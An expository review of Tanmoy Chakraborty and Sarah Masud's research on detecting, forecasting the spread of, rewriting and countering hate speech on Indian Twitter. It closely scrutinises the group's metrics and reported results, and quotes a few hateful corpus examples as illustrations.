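# Tanmoy Chakraborty's research on detecting, forecasting and softening hate speech

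## The research programme and the concepts it uses

Tanmoy Chakraborty is a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi who works on language processing and social networks. Since about 2020 he and various students and colleagues have built programs that detect hate speech on social media, forecast how it will spread and rewrite it in milder words. Most of their data comes from Twitter, now X, and much of it concerns Indian politics, in English or a mixture of Hindi and English.

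Chakraborty completed his PhD at IIT Kharagpur in 2015 and then did postdoctoral work at the University of Maryland. In May 2017 he began teaching at the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology, Delhi (IIIT Delhi). He moved to IIT Delhi, a separate institution, in September 2022, according to *Tanmoy Chakraborty*, his profile on the conference-talk site Underline. He founded and leads the Laboratory for Computational Social Systems (LCS2), where hate speech is one of several research subjects.

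His main co-author on hate speech is Sarah Masud, who joined LCS2 as a research assistant and stayed for a doctorate. In an interview for AIhub's *DataLike*, she recalled starting the project in early 2020, during the protests against India's Citizenship Amendment Act, a law that eases citizenship for migrants of several religions but not for Muslims. As a Muslim woman, she had seen minority voices misrepresented and marginalized on social media. Chakraborty and Vikram Goyal of IIIT Delhi jointly supervised her thesis. Md Shad Akhtar, also of IIIT Delhi, mentored her and co-wrote several of the papers. Wipro AI, part of the Indian technology company Wipro, provided funding and industrial support. Amitava Das and Vinutha BN led that collaboration, and Das co-wrote the group's 2021 paper on how hate spreads.

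### What counts as hate speech

No legal definition of hate speech holds in every country, so the group uses one from the United Nations. It covers any communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person or group because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender or another identity factor. *Nipping in the Bud* (Chakraborty and Masud, 2022), an overview of the early work, and *Quantifying the Role of Contextual Signals for Modelling Hateful Text* (Masud, 2025), Masud's doctoral thesis, both start from this definition. The identity factors that matter vary by place. Masud notes that caste in India takes the position that race has in the United States.

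Toxic speech is the widest category in her scheme and covers rude, disrespectful or aggressive language that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Offensive speech uses derogatory or abusive phrases to call somebody inferior. Hate speech is narrower than either, because it depends on who the target is. A driver who calls a cyclist an idiot is being offensive. If the driver writes that people of the cyclist's religion should not be allowed on the road, that is hate speech. The categories overlap enough for one to help predict another. In a study of Hindi-English posts by Sengupta and others in the group, which Chakraborty and Masud summarize, an overtly aggressive text was 25% more likely to be hateful than texts of other classes, and knowing that a text was not aggressive halved the chance that it was hateful.

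The group's definition of hate speech is difficult to apply in practice. Chakraborty and Masud treat the intent to harm an already vulnerable group as the common core of hate speech, whatever the country or period. Yet Masud concedes that nobody can reliably establish intent, or who holds power over whom, from posts by strangers online. A model therefore learns how annotators, the people who label posts for training, interpret a post, which may not match what its author meant.

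Explicit hate contains a slur or attacks its target openly, while implicit hate attacks by hint, code or stereotype. "Funny how quiet the street got once that sort moved out" has no word that a filter could catch, but most readers will infer the accusation. Masud calls the unstated part the implied stereotype, and praise can also imply one. Her example is "Asians are good at Maths", which she reads as suggesting that they are good at nothing else. A hate lexicon (a dictionary of slurs and abusive terms) misses the sentence about the street. It also cannot determine whether "kimchi" is a pickle or an insult to Koreans, or whether a slur comes from an attacker or from a member of the group it once demeaned.

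The group calls the severity of hate speech "hate intensity" but measures it differently across projects. In the work on rewriting, people score a post from 1 to 10. In the work on reply threads, the score combines a classifier's output with values from a word list, so it is not comparable with the scores from the rewriting work.

### Five difficulties

In their 2022 overview, Chakraborty and Masud name five obstacles to automatic moderation, and most of the group's projects address at least one of them.

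The first problem is that hate speech has no agreed definition. Platforms set their own rules, and researchers use "hate speech" as an umbrella term for toxicity, abuse, provocation and more. Two datasets with the same label can therefore contain rather different material, so a model that does well on one may do badly on the other for reasons unrelated to its quality. Chakraborty and Masud also conclude that banning a user over a single post is not a long-term solution when malicious intent is this hard to determine.

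Hate speech detection also depends on context. Language changes, and offenders deliberately change it to evade filters, while many detectors rely on fixed, hand-made lexicons. Even a well-informed reader often cannot judge a post in isolation. For example, "Time to clean up this neighbourhood" is harmless on the morning of a litter-picking day but may be a threat on the night after a religious riot.

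Hateful content can also combine several media. The overview concentrates on memes, which combine a picture and a caption that may each be harmless alone. Pramanick, Chakraborty and others collected about 3,500 memes on COVID-19 and used models to judge whether each was harmful. The best model, which used both image and text, was right 81.36% of the time, against 90.68% for human experts. The gap was similar for identifying whom a meme harmed (75.5% against 86.01%). Masud's thesis deals only with text.

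Hate speech data is scarce. A random sample of tweets contains very little hate, so researchers have to search for it. Platform rules stop them from sharing the text, so they publish the posts' identification numbers instead. By the time another team downloads the posts, moderators have removed much of the explicit hate. The second team therefore has a milder dataset under the same name, which makes published scores harder to compare. Labels also become outdated as what counts as hateful changes. Data has become harder to get since 2022 because, Masud reports, platforms have withdrawn free access to it. She told AIhub that the group needed almost two years to publish its large study of hate in the Indian context.

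The last problem is the number of languages. Code-mixed text, which switches languages within a post, makes every other problem harder. In Hinglish, the Hindi-English mixture common on Indian social media, writers often spell Hindi words in Latin letters, so a program must first work out which language each word belongs to. Chakraborty and Masud give the example of "main", which means "primary" in English and "I, myself" in Hindi. "Main point samajh gaya" can therefore mean "I understood the point" or, with the subject left out as Hindi allows, "understood the main point". In a hateful post, a program that misreads such a word can mistake who is speaking about whom.

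### Context as a remedy

The overall argument of Masud's thesis is that models of hate speech improve when they receive more than the post itself. She reasons that people recognize hate by drawing on knowledge of the world and lived experience, which a program given only one sentence lacks. She calls any added information a contextual signal. Some signals come from inside the platform, such as the author's earlier posts or the network of followers. Exogenous signals come from outside it, such as news headlines. Annotators can supply others, such as a label for the target group or a written explanation of what a post implies.

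Masud supports the argument with five pairs of datasets and models, and reports that context helps methods as different as logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and large language models that receive only an instruction. In the 2024 experiments with language models, context helped unevenly. According to the abstract on her publication page, *Sarah Masud*, she and four co-authors tested two models on six datasets in five languages. Geographical cues in the prompt brought the models' labels closer to those of the region, but asking a model to adopt a persona made its labels vary.

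Masud warns against relying on a single approach, since some signals are hard to collect at scale and none helps everywhere. In a study of programs that explain implicit hate, Yadav, Masud and colleagues supplied the programs with facts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked statements about the world. When they replaced the most relevant facts with random ones, the expected drop in performance did not occur. A better score after adding context therefore does not prove that the model used the content of that context. Showing that it did calls for a comparison with a random or scrambled signal of the same size.

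### Before and after a post appears

Content moderation means reviewing, flagging and removing harmful posts. The main practical reason to automate part of it is that the volume overburdens human moderators and the material distresses them. Research and practice have mostly been reactive, meaning that moderation begins once a post is public and moderators make the decision. Proactive moderation takes place before publication. In the form that Masud favours, a program suggests a less intense wording and the user decides what to post. This spares the target from seeing the original but intrudes on the writer.

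The group's first main papers, published in 2021, introduced RETINA, a model that predicts who will retweet hateful posts, and a method for forecasting how hateful a reply thread will become. In 2022 the group published the overview and NACL, a system that rewrites hateful posts to make them less intense. GOTHate, a collection of labelled Indian tweets, followed in 2023, and FiADD, a training method for detecting implicit hate, in 2024. Masud submitted her thesis in September 2025.

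Chakraborty's most important hate-speech papers of 2025 and 2026 concern counterspeech, which means replying to a hateful post without removing it. In earlier work from the lab, *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF* (2024), Amey Hengle and five co-authors assembled 13,952 replies to 3,488 hateful statements and trained a model to write replies with a chosen purpose, such as informing or denouncing. In *Counterspeech the ultimate shield!*, Kumar, Bandhakavi and Chakraborty (2025) added a choice of emotion. They report that their model's replies matched the requested purpose about 38% better than those of earlier models and scored 2 to 3% higher on ROUGE, which counts words shared with a human-written reference reply.

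The ROUGE gains deserve little weight, given the lab's own evidence. For *CSEval*, Hengle, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had five experts rate 7,926 machine-written replies for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitability for use without editing. ROUGE and similar scores correlated poorly with these ratings. The task was hard for the experts too, whose agreement was 0.473 in the first round and 0.681 in the second, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They disagreed most about suitability, which is arguably what moderators care about most.

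*Counter with Evidence!* (Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty, August 2026) is the newest and most ambitious of these papers. It starts from the observation that a false statistic and a dehumanizing insult need different answers. Its system, FIRE, compares a hateful post with labelled examples and assigns it to one of five types: misinformation, stereotype, conspiracy, dehumanization or non-factual abuse. A small language model then identifies the target, explains its interpretation of the post and writes a search query. For the first three types, the system searches the web for evidence. A second small model writes the reply. Both models have under two billion parameters, and the team trained neither for the task. They trained only the component that finds similar examples.

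Nath and colleagues report that FIRE's replies were about 12% more factually accurate, fit the type of hate about 11% better, and were about 11% less toxic than those of the strongest competing systems. Human judges also preferred FIRE's replies. The evidence for conspiracies is limited because they make up only 16 of the 489 test cases. All of these measures assess the text of the replies. Testing whether a reply changes the mind of the person who posted the hate, or of other readers, would take a different kind of experiment.

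### Why accuracy misleads

Because hate is rare in most samples, a model can have high accuracy without ever detecting it. For example, in a test set of 3,807 tweets, of which 129 are hateful, a model that always answers "not hateful" would be right 3,678 times, an accuracy of 96.6%.

Macro-F1 exposes this. For each class, precision is the share of posts the model put in the class that belong there, and recall is the share of posts belonging there that the model found. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores, so a class of 129 posts counts as much as a class of 3,678. For the useless model, the "not hateful" class has a precision of 0.966 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.983. The hateful class has a recall of zero, so its F1 counts as zero and the average is about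 0.49.

Suppose another model finds 65 of the 129 hateful tweets and wrongly flags 65 harmless ones. It is also right 3,678 times, so its accuracy is the same, but its macro-F1 is about 0.74. On data this lopsided, a model that ignores hate altogether scores near 0.5, so that is the floor. Small differences above the floor also need care, because with only 129 hateful tweets, finding ten more or ten fewer changes the recall for hate by almost eight percentage points.

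## Forecasting who posts hate and how it spreads

The group began its forecasting work by asking who on Twitter would post hate and who would pass it on. Masud, Dutta and colleagues (2020) built models for both tasks in *Hate is the New Infodemic*, presented in 2021 at ICDE, a data-engineering conference. They argued that the severity of hate speech depends on how far it spreads, so an early forecast could help moderators more than another detector of single posts.

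### Ten weeks of Indian Twitter

Between 3 February and 14 April 2020, the team tracked India's trending hashtags every day. The period included protests against the Citizenship Amendment Act, riots in Delhi and the first wave of COVID-19. They collected 31,133 English-language tweets by 13,965 users under 34 hashtags, and recorded who retweeted each one and when. They then traced followers out to three steps, which brought in about 41 million accounts. The users' own histories contained 163 million tweets. For the exogenous signal, they gathered 683,419 news articles and kept 319,179 headlines after filtering.

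Three annotators aged 22 to 27, all experienced in analysing online hate, labelled 17,877 of the tweets as hateful or not, following Twitter's policy. The majority decided each label, and agreement was 0.58 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Masud and colleagues consider this typical of hate speech data. In her thesis, Masud calls the dataset ConInHate (Contextual Indian Hate) and gives a larger count of 23,748 labelled tweets, about 1,100 of them hateful, with the same agreement.

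A classifier labelled everything else, including the users' old tweets. The team retrained an existing design on their own labels and reached a macro-F1 of 0.59. The original model, without retraining, scored 0.48, about what a model gets by never flagging anything. Masud attributes the gap to the Western data used to train the original model. But 0.59 is still not high, and the classifier's mistakes carry over into the forecasting models, both as training labels and as part of each user's record of past hate. The team did use only human labels to test the forecasts of who posts hate, though.

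Hate varied a lot by topic, making up 1.96% of tweets under #COVID_19 and 12.07% under #WarisPathan, named after a politician. The same person could also be hateful on one subject and not on another. Some users attacked people over China and the virus, others over the citizenship protests. One of Masud's examples of variation by topic looks like a misprint. She contrasts #Hindus_Under_Attack, at 10.1% hate, with #HinduLivesMatter, at 0.12%, but 0.12% of the latter's 392 tweets is less than half a tweet. Two other hashtags have similarly impossible values. These entries are probably fractions printed as percentages, which would put #HinduLivesMatter at about 12% hate, slightly above #Hindus_Under_Attack.

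### How hateful tweets spread

On average, hateful tweets got considerably more retweets than other tweets. They got most of their retweets soon after posting and then stalled, while other tweets kept spreading slowly for longer.

Masud and colleagues also counted what epidemiologists would call susceptible users, people who could have seen a tweet because they follow its author or a retweeter, but have not reacted to it. Hateful tweets had fewer susceptible users even though they were retweeted more. The team's main explanation is an echo chamber, where the people who share hate mostly follow one another, so each new retweet reaches people who have already seen the post. They also suggest that some hate may spread outside the follower network, for instance through paid promotion, and that organized groups may be behind the early burst.

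The echo chamber is plausible, though Masud's thesis calls it only a possible explanation. The counts alone don't establish it, because there would also be fewer susceptible users if the people who retweet hate had fewer followers. Measuring how much the retweeters' followers overlap would distinguish the two explanations.

Pooling all the hashtags is also a problem because some of the apparent advantage of hate may come from the topics that attract it. #IslamoPhobicIndianMedia had the most hateful tweets, roughly 360, and the highest average number of retweets (15.46, against 6.38 for #COVID_19). Comparing hateful and other tweets within each hashtag would remove the effect of topic.

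An earlier study, *Spread of hate speech in online social media* (Mathew, Dutt and colleagues, 2018), found a similar early burst on Gab, a lightly moderated network popular with people banned from Twitter. The researchers collected 21 million posts by 341,000 users and compared hateful users rather than hateful posts. To identify hateful users, they started with 1,863 people who had each written at least ten posts containing a term from a list of slurs. They then spread a "belief" score through the network of reposts, so that users who often reposted hateful users also scored highly. This gave them 1,055 hateful users, who made up 0.3% of accounts but produced 18.65% of posts.

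Posts by these users spread faster, wider and deeper than posts by 62,827 non-hateful users, and other hateful users were the first to repost them. But the average differences were tiny. A hateful user's post involved 1.27 people on average, including its author, compared with 1.22 for a non-hateful user's, or one extra reposter for every 20 posts. The differences were statistically significant, which is unsurprising with millions of posts, but they disappeared inside Gab's closed groups. Both studies therefore found that hate is shared early, but the Gab study provides little evidence that it is shared much more.

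### Predicting who will post hate

For the first forecasting task, the model receives a user and a hashtag and estimates the probability that the user's tweet on that hashtag will be hateful. Masud and colleagues write this as a function of four inputs, which they turned into 3,645 numbers:

- **The user's history.** This includes the words of their 30 latest tweets, the ratio of hateful to other tweets among them, counts of 209 terms from an Indian hate lexicon, the retweets that their hateful tweets had earned, their follower count and the age of the account.
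- **The topic.** A single number measures how similar the user's recent tweets are to the hashtag.
- **Trending hashtags.** The model receives the day's top 50.
- **News.** The model receives the average word weights of the 60 latest headlines.

They left out the follower network because too much of it was hidden by privacy settings or missing from the crawl.

Every example in the data is a tweet that someone posted, and the team set the moment of prediction just before it. The model therefore predicts whether a user who is about to tweet will be hateful, not whether the user will tweet at all. This is an easier problem than the phrase "who will post hate" suggests.

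The team trained six standard classifiers on 15,225 tweets, 611 of them hateful, and tested them on 3,807, of which 129 were hateful. On the original data, the models mostly predicted "not hateful" and had macro-F1 scores between 0.49 and 0.55. The team then downsampled the data by discarding some of the non-hateful tweets. After that, a decision tree scored highest, at 0.65, and four of the other five models came within 0.03 of it.

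The tree's macro-F1 of 0.65 can't have come from the full test set. Its accuracy was 0.74, which on 3,807 tweets means about 990 mistakes. Even if it caught all 129 hateful tweets and every mistake was a false alarm, its precision for hate would be 129 out of 1,119, and its macro-F1 would be only 0.53. Downsampling probably reduced the test data as well as the training data. If so, the jump from about 0.5 to 0.65 partly reflects an easier test, and the score overstates how well the tree would do on ordinary Twitter traffic, where it would raise many more false alarms for each hateful tweet it found. These false alarms would matter in any use of the forecasts because they would be about people who had not yet posted anything.

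To find out which inputs mattered, the team removed them one group at a time:

| Input removed | Macro-F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| User history | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| News | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Trending hashtags | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Topic | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The original table's caption swaps the symbol for news with the symbol for trending hashtags. The figures above follow the row labels because those agree with the text.

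Masud and colleagues conclude that history and news are the most important inputs, but the AUC scores make this less certain. AUC measures how well a model separates the two classes, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Removing the news left AUC at 0.66, so the tree apparently told hateful tweets from others about as well as before, but with a different balance of misses and false alarms. Removing the history lowered AUC by only 0.02.

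Timing could also explain the news result. The model receives the same 60 headlines for everyone who tweets at a given moment, so the headlines also identify the date. A model could learn that tweets from the days of the Delhi riots were more often hateful without using the meaning of the headlines. Masud and colleagues report an 80:20 split between training and test data but not whether the test tweets came later. Training on the early weeks and testing on the later ones would show whether the headlines help predict hate during new events.

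Removing the topic input changed nothing, so the experiment gives no evidence that the team's explicit measure of topic helps. Topics may still matter, because the words of a user's recent tweets also reflect what the user cares about, and the trending hashtags and headlines reflect what everyone is discussing. The team also limited the tree to five levels, which allows at most 31 yes-or-no splits among 3,645 inputs, so it may never have used the one number for topic. The "topic-aware" in the paper's subtitle is still a fair description of how the team posed the problem, hashtag by hashtag.

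### Predicting who will retweet

RETINA (Retweeter Identifier Network with Exogenous Attention) deals with the second task. Given a tweet, it estimates the probability that each candidate, such as a follower of the author, will retweet it.

It begins with the news. A standard technique called Doc2Vec turns the tweet into a list of 50 numbers and each of the 60 latest headlines into a list of 500. RETINA multiplies the tweet's list by a learned matrix to get a query, *q*. It multiplies each headline's list by two other learned matrices to get a key, *k*, and a value, *v*. All three have 64 numbers. The query and a key have a large product when the tweet and the headline match in ways that training has found useful. The model turns these products into weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the values:

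weight of headline *i* = softmax(*q* · *kᵢ* / √64)

news summary = sum over all headlines of (weight of headline *i* × *vᵢ*)

Softmax raises *e* to the power of each product and divides by the total. The division by √64 keeps it from putting nearly all the weight on one headline. (As printed in the paper, the division comes after the softmax, where it would not have this effect.)

RETINA then processes most of the history described above, the trending hashtags, and the hate terms and other words in the tweet. It also uses two measures of the candidate's closeness to the author: the number of steps between them in the follower network, and how often the candidate has retweeted the author. A neural layer compresses these inputs, and the model joins the result to the news summary.

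The static version of the model has one final layer, which gives the probability that the candidate will ever retweet. The dynamic version replaces that layer with a gated recurrent unit, a network with a memory, and gives a probability for each successive time interval.

Since few people retweet any given tweet, the training loss puts extra weight on those who do:

*L* = −*w* · *t* · log(*p*) − (1 − *t*) · log(1 − *p*)

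Here *t* is 1 if the person retweeted and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the predicted probability. The weight *w* is λ(log *C* − log *C*⁺), where *C* is the number of training cases and *C*⁺ the number of retweeters among them. The team chose λ = 2 for the static version and 2.5 for the dynamic one. If one case in 100 were a retweet, the static weight would be 2 × ln(100), or about 9.2, so the penalty for missing a retweeter would be about nine times that for an equally confident false alarm.

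The team trained RETINA on 3,057 tweets and tested it on 765. They compared it with ordinary classifiers and with TopoLSTM, a neural network that predicts the next person to share a post from the order in which others shared it. For this comparison, they ranked the candidates by probability and calculated MAP@20, which is high when the real retweeters are near the top of the first 20 names.

| Model | Macro-F1 with news | Macro-F1 without news | MAP@20 with news | MAP@20 without news |
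|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETINA, dynamic | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| RETINA, static | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Decision tree | 0.68 | 0.54 | – | – |
| TopoLSTM | – | – | – | 0.60 |

Masud and colleagues give RETINA's best macro-F1 as 0.85 in the abstract and 0.89 in the results, without explaining the difference.

The static version has no clear advantage over simpler methods. Logistic regression with news matched its macro-F1 and had a better AUC (0.79 against 0.73), even though memory limits restricted the regression to 15 headlines per tweet. TopoLSTM ranked retweeters slightly better overall. The dynamic version is more successful, but it has a different task, predicting for every interval, so the gap between 0.70 and 0.89 doesn't measure the improvement in design alone.

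Adding news raised the macro-F1 of logistic regression from 0.49 to 0.70, a much larger gain than RETINA's, but it can't have helped predict which followers would retweet. Logistic regression adds up its inputs, and all candidates for one tweet share the same headlines, so the news raises or lowers their scores together. It can only help predict which tweets will attract more retweets. The same holds for the static version of RETINA, where the news summary enters just before the final layer, and its MAP@20 hardly changed. The dynamic version can combine news with facts about the person, and news improved its ranking score from 0.69 to 0.78. This is the best evidence in the paper that headlines help identify who will retweet.

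RETINA is most useful for hateful tweets. TopoLSTM's MAP@20 was 0.59 on other tweets but 0.43 on hateful ones, while dynamic RETINA's rose from 0.74 to 0.80. Static RETINA also beat TopoLSTM on hateful tweets, with 0.54. Chakraborty and Masud explain that models using only the network learn the patterns of the non-hateful majority, and that a user's history supplies the missing information. This seems right, but the paper doesn't test it directly by running RETINA without the history. TopoLSTM also ranks only users it has already seen sharing posts, so the two models rank slightly different groups of people.

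RETINA's predicted number of retweets was furthest off in the earliest intervals and became nearly exact later on. Hateful tweets collect most of their retweets early, so the forecast is least accurate when moderators could prevent the most spread.

### Hate in reply threads

RETINA covers only retweets, but as Masud and colleagues acknowledge, people also spread hate by writing new posts and by replying. *Would Your Tweet Invoke Hate on the Fly?* (Dahiya, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that uses a tweet and its first few replies to forecast how hateful the next replies will be.

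*Forecasting the presence and intensity of hostility on Instagram* (2018) had already used the opening comments under a post to predict whether hostile ones would follow, and how intense the hostility would be. Dahiya and colleagues instead forecast how the intensity rises and falls as the thread goes on.

DESSERT is a model that forecasts the hate intensity of replies in a thread. Each reply's score combines a classifier's probability of hate with hand-assigned values for hate words. A moving window turns the thread into a series of intensities, and the model predicts the next window from the earlier ones. DESSERT is a state-space model, which means it assumes that the thread has a hidden condition that changes over time and that the measured intensities are noisy readings of it. It learns the equations for that change with a neural network, whereas in the classical version someone has to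 write them down. It also estimates how uncertain its forecast is.

*Forecasting hate intensity of reply threads on twitter* (Snehil, 2021), a thesis from the same project, describes the dataset as about 4,500 tweets on four controversial topics, with their full reply threads. Chakraborty and Masud mention 1,500 threads with an average length of 200, possibly a subset. DESSERT's forecasts had a correlation of 0.67 with the computed intensities, against 0.557 for the best existing model. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation the forecasts account for, about 45% against 31%. The average error fell from 43% to 31%.

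The thesis also covers DRAGNET, which sorts past threads into clusters with similar curves, such as those that start calmly and escalate. It then uses the clusters as prior knowledge about a new thread. Compared with the best existing model, DRAGNET had a 9.4% higher correlation and a 19% lower root-mean-square error, a measure that penalizes large misses. A 2022 extension, DRAGNET++, also uses the meaning of the tweets and who replied to whom. The group tested it on three public Twitter datasets, including one of replies to racist remarks.

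Before doing any modelling, Dahiya and colleagues found that the hate intensity of a tweet had no significant correlation with that of its replies, and that many harmless tweets ended up with thoroughly hateful threads. A moderator who checks only opening posts would miss these threads. The researchers propose using the forecasts to decide which threads need constant watching.

How far to trust these forecasts depends on the intensity score, which relies on a classifier and a word list. Both are poor at recognizing implicit hate, so the score may have missed hate in some of the "harmless" opening tweets, and the forecasts may miss it in replies. A correlation of 0.67 means that DESSERT is fairly good at predicting the scores that the program will give to the next replies, but human readers might score those replies differently. Chakraborty and Masud report that DESSERT stayed more reliable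 than its rivals when the team swapped the underlying classifier, which shows that its advantage doesn't depend on one particular classifier. They also note that existing classifiers are biased against the communities they should protect, and swapping one for another doesn't remove a bias that both share.

Later work by another group suggests that the opening tweet can help predict abusive replies, though not through its own hatefulness. In *Will I Get Hate Speech?*, Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues (2025) predicted the number of abusive replies before a tweet was posted, with no early replies to learn from. Content features worked well, and adding features of the author's identity made no difference. The two results are compatible because a polite post on an inflammatory subject can provoke abuse. Together, they suggest that a system could warn a writer before posting, then use a model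 like DESSERT once replies arrive.

### Repeating the experiments

All the results on who posts and retweets hate come from one country, one language and ten unusually tense weeks. The obvious next step is to collect the same kind of data for a quieter period or another country.

That has become much harder without the free access to Twitter's data that Masud and her colleagues had in 2020. Researchers can still reanalyse the published data, for instance by splitting it by date or comparing tweets within a hashtag, but they would need a large budget or the platform's cooperation to build a second network of 41 million accounts.

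## Rewriting posts to lower their hate intensity

*Proactively Reducing the Hate Intensity of Online Posts via Hate Speech Normalization* (Masud, Bedi and colleagues, 2022) introduced NACL, the group's system for suggesting milder wordings. "Normalization" here means lowering a post's hate intensity while keeping most of its meaning, though the name is unfortunate because it sounds like making hate normal.

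### Less hate, not none

Earlier programs tried to turn offensive text into inoffensive text. Masud and colleagues deliberately aim only to reduce the intensity of the hate. They think asking people to remove all the hate from a post demands too big a change in behaviour and may backfire, whereas a milder version of what the person wanted to write could be a first step. Bans can backfire too, because banned users move to platforms with looser rules. Suggesting a milder version keeps the user on the platform and gives moderators time to see whether their behaviour improves.

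The tool is meant for people who post hate but might respond to a nudge, though the paper doesn't estimate how many such people there are. The team accepts that others spread hate constantly and on purpose, and leaves them to be dealt with through user reports and bans.

### The scale and the corpus

The team took 4,423 hateful posts from existing English datasets. Two annotators scored each post from 1 to 10, and a third settled the 11% of cases in which they disagreed. The guidelines were:

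- **8 to 10:** the post calls for violence or promotes hate crime.
- **6 to 7:** it consists mainly of sexist or racist terms, or claims that one race or gender is superior.
- **4 to 5:** most of the hate is in offensive hashtags.
- **1 to 3:** it uses dark humour or implicit hate.

The annotators also marked the hate spans, the stretches of words that carry the hate. The final corpus has 3,027 posts, each with a milder version and intensity scores for both. These posts contain 5,732 spans, about three words long on average. The team left out the other 1,396 posts because they were already mild or had no explicit span to rewrite. Masud adds in her thesis that the hate filled the whole post in some of these.

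This scale measures how openly a post attacks people more than how much harm it might do. In their conference slides, Masud and colleagues define intensity as explicitness. The annotators gave an 8 to a birthday greeting that ends in a slur, but only a 2 to "firefighter is a job for white people". The 2 looks wrong even under the guidelines, which put racial superiority at 6 or 7. But the scale is designed to score implicit hate low, so a rewrite can succeed on it by turning explicit hate into implicit hate.

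In one pair from the corpus, the original post calls a group "half breed trash" and says that no "filthy native" should be allowed to speak to a European. The human rewrite, "No native should be allowed to speak to any European," removes the insults but keeps the demand.

### How NACL works

NACL (Neural hAte speeCh normaLizer) starts from a post that some other program has already flagged as hateful. It has three stages:

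1. **Score the intensity.** BERT, a language model that represents each word in its context, turns the post into numbers. A network that reads in both directions then reduces them to a single score. Only posts above 5 go further.
2. **Mark the hate spans.** A second network labels each word as the beginning of a span, the continuation of one, or outside any span. Its last layer chooses the most probable sequence of labels for the whole post, so each label depends on its neighbours.
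3. **Rewrite the spans.** BART, a language model pretrained to restore damaged text, reads the post and writes a replacement for each span. NACL puts the replacements into the post and scores the result with the network from stage 1.

One of the paper's milder examples, with an intensity of 6, is a tweet that tells somebody "you shouldn't be putting it out there", with insults on either side. NACL keeps the sentence and deletes the insults. Human raters gave the result an average intensity of 2.36, and 3.90 out of 5 for keeping the meaning.

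To train BART, the team combined two things. The ordinary loss, ℓ, is low when BART gives high probability to the words of the human rewrite. The reward, *R*, depends on the intensity of BART's own rewrite:

*R* = 5 − intensity

*L* = ℓ + (1 − *R*)

If the rewrite scores 4, *R* is 1 and the total loss *L* is ℓ. If it scores 8, *R* is −3 and *L* is ℓ + 4. The larger loss for the more hateful rewrite should push BART towards milder words.

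It is unclear whether adding the intensity score to the loss affects what BART learns. Training calculates how the loss would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. This is straightforward for ℓ, because word probabilities change smoothly with the weights. But the intensity score depends on the words BART actually chose, and a tiny change in a weight usually leaves those words, and so the score, unchanged. BART therefore can't learn from the score if it is simply added to the loss.

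Two standard ways around this are to multiply the reward by the log-probability of the chosen words, which does change smoothly, or to give the scorer a weighted blend of possible words. Neither the paper nor Masud's thesis describes such a step. Both give the formulas above and state that backpropagation, the usual method for calculating these changes, minimizes *L*. If the team added no such step, BART learned only from the human rewrites.

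The effect of the threshold is similarly doubtful. *L* is ℓ + intensity − 4 with a threshold of 5, and ℓ + intensity − 2 with a threshold of 3. These differ only by a constant, which has no effect on training, yet the threshold of 5 gave much better results. The improvement must come from something else, such as a difference in which posts entered training, or from chance. Training BART without the reward would have shown whether the reward helps, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

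### How accurate the scores and spans are

Masud and colleagues report a root-mean-square error of 0.136 for the intensity scores. That figure can't be on the 1-to-10 scale if the errors listed in the paper come from the test set. With 455 test posts, it implies that the squared errors add up to about 8.4 (455 × 0.136²). The paper lists one error of 4 points and two of 6, and the 4-point error alone would add 16 to the sum. Even if the test set was 15% of all 4,423 scored posts, the sum would be only about 12.

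That is an inference, since the paper doesn't state which set the mistakes come from, but the reported correlation of 0.766 supports it. It implies that the error is at least 64% of the standard deviation of the human scores, so the standard deviation would be at most 0.21. That is far too small for scores that run from 1 to 10, but reasonable if the team rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. In that case, the typical error is a little over one point on the original scale.

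The rival models' errors, between 1.77 and 4.94, look like errors on the original scale, so NACL's lead is probably much smaller than it appears. The correlation doesn't depend on the scale, and NACL's is clearly higher than the best rival's, at 0.766 against 0.556.

Finding the spans is harder. The model's F1 score was 0.622 and its recall was 0.634, so it missed more than a third of the marked spans or got their ends wrong. SpanBERT, an existing model designed for spans, had an F1 score of 0.614. A missed span stays in the post (a "cascading failure" in the slides). In one example, NACL left an obscenity in place. In the example about natives and Europeans, it replaced a slur with "Mexicans" and "filthy" with "disgusting".

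### How good the rewrites are

NACL's rewrites scored 82.27 on BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many word sequences a text shares with a human reference. The best competing method, which looks up a milder phrase for each hate span in a dictionary, scored 55.18.

The high score is partly due to copying. An average post has 23 words and about two spans of three words each, so roughly three-quarters of the words need no change. Masud and colleagues acknowledge this, but they don't report the score for leaving the post unchanged, which would show how much NACL adds. *Demonstrations Are All You Need* (2023), a study of paraphrasing offensive text, argues that models like BART may keep some of the toxicity because their developers optimize them for such automatic scores.

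The human ratings are more informative. Twenty people rated rewrites of 15 test posts without knowing which system had written them. The average intensity fell from 7.7 to 4.08, and to 4.38 with the dictionary, whose output was barely readable. Fifteen posts is a small sample, even with 20 raters.

The team then tried posts from other collections:

| Source of posts | Intensity after rewriting (1–10) | Fluency (1–5) | Adequacy (1–5) |
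|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 4.08 | 4.38 | 4.16 |
| Reddit | 3.25 | 3.80 | 1.92 |
| Gab | 3.29 | 4.25 | 2.71 |
| Facebook | 3.20 | 4.05 | 2.60 |

Adequacy, which measures how well the rewrite keeps the meaning, dropped sharply. On Reddit it was closer to the minimum of 1 than to the middle of the scale. Masud and colleagues emphasize that NACL still beat two rivals, but a rewrite that loses the writer's point is of little use. Low intensity combined with low adequacy suggests that NACL cut too much from unfamiliar posts. The Facebook posts even came from a collection that the team had also used for its own corpus.

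Adequacy scores also reflect more than meaning. The raters were told to mark down any rewrite that failed to reduce the hate, which lowers the scores of systems that change little.

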